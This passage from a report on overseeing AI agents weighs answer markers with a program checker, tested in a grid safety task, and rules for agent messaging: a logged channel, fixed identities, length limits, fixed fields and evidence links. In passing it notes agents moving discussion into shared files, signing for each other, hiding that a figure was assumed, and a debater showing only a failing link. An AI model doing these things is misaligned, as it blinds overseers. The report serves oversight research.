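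In a safety test, a model moved around a grid to reach objects while avoiding hazards such as lava. When its reasoning ended in an unsafe move, a program searched the marked answers for a safe one to use instead. It found a safe move in over 80 per cent of such cases, and the share of successful runs rose from 46 to 96 per cent. With the markers but without the program, the share stayed at 46 per cent. The gain depended on a checker that could classify moves almost perfectly, which is much easier in a small grid than in an office. A language model classified the moves poorly, even with the markers.

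The overseers in these tests were a model and a program, so the results don't show whether people would review reasoning more accurately with markers. Markers could at least let a person read much less. In the chair order, the marked answers might show the total changing from "$4,480 plus delivery" to "$4,540", and the reader could search the text between them for a page that gave the delivery charge. Markers might also help when a model settles on an answer long before stating it in its ordinary text, because the training is meant to make the model state each new answer as soon as it reaches one.

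### Rules for messages between agents

Developers could also require agents to message each other through one logged channel, with named senders, a length limit, fixed fields and links to evidence. Under all five rules, the searcher's message might give its name, the chair price of $4,480 with a link to Supplier B's page, and a delivery charge of $60 marked "assumed", with no link. Only links have been tested fairly directly with human reviewers, in the Microsoft studies. The closest evidence for the other rules comes from work with a different purpose.

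A single logged channel makes it easier to find everyone involved, as the agents' board did in the July investigation. The investigators did not compare reviewers with and without such a channel. The channel would have to include shared files, because agents can move their discussion there.

Software that attached a fixed identity to every message would stop agents from signing for one another and prevent the confusion over names that misled the same investigators. The benefit seems clear, but this is a single case, and the investigators did not measure how many errors fixed identities would have prevented.

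The debate experiments provide some evidence from human readers about length limits. Carro and colleagues gave every debater the same 100-word limit, so we can't tell from their experiment whether the limit helped. Liu and colleagues found that longer arguments moved verdicts towards the longer side by 11.1 percentage points, but the interval runs from −0.8 to 22.3, which includes zero. A limit could also backfire if it led agents to use shorthand that outsiders can't read.

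Fixed fields make omissions visible. In free text, the searcher could leave out that the delivery charge was a guess. If a field required it to choose between "looked up" and "assumed", it would have to report the guess or make a false statement that software could check against the log. Cui and colleagues' markers are a simple form of fixed field, but only for software overseers. People did somewhat better with the Microsoft checklist than with the other short displays, though differences between the tasks may explain this.

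The Microsoft researchers tested links to evidence together with the checklist, and the links did not help reviewers catch more wrong answers. People may not open enough of them. In a debate, the opposing model could follow every link and show the judge only the one that fails, such as a delivery page that never loaded.
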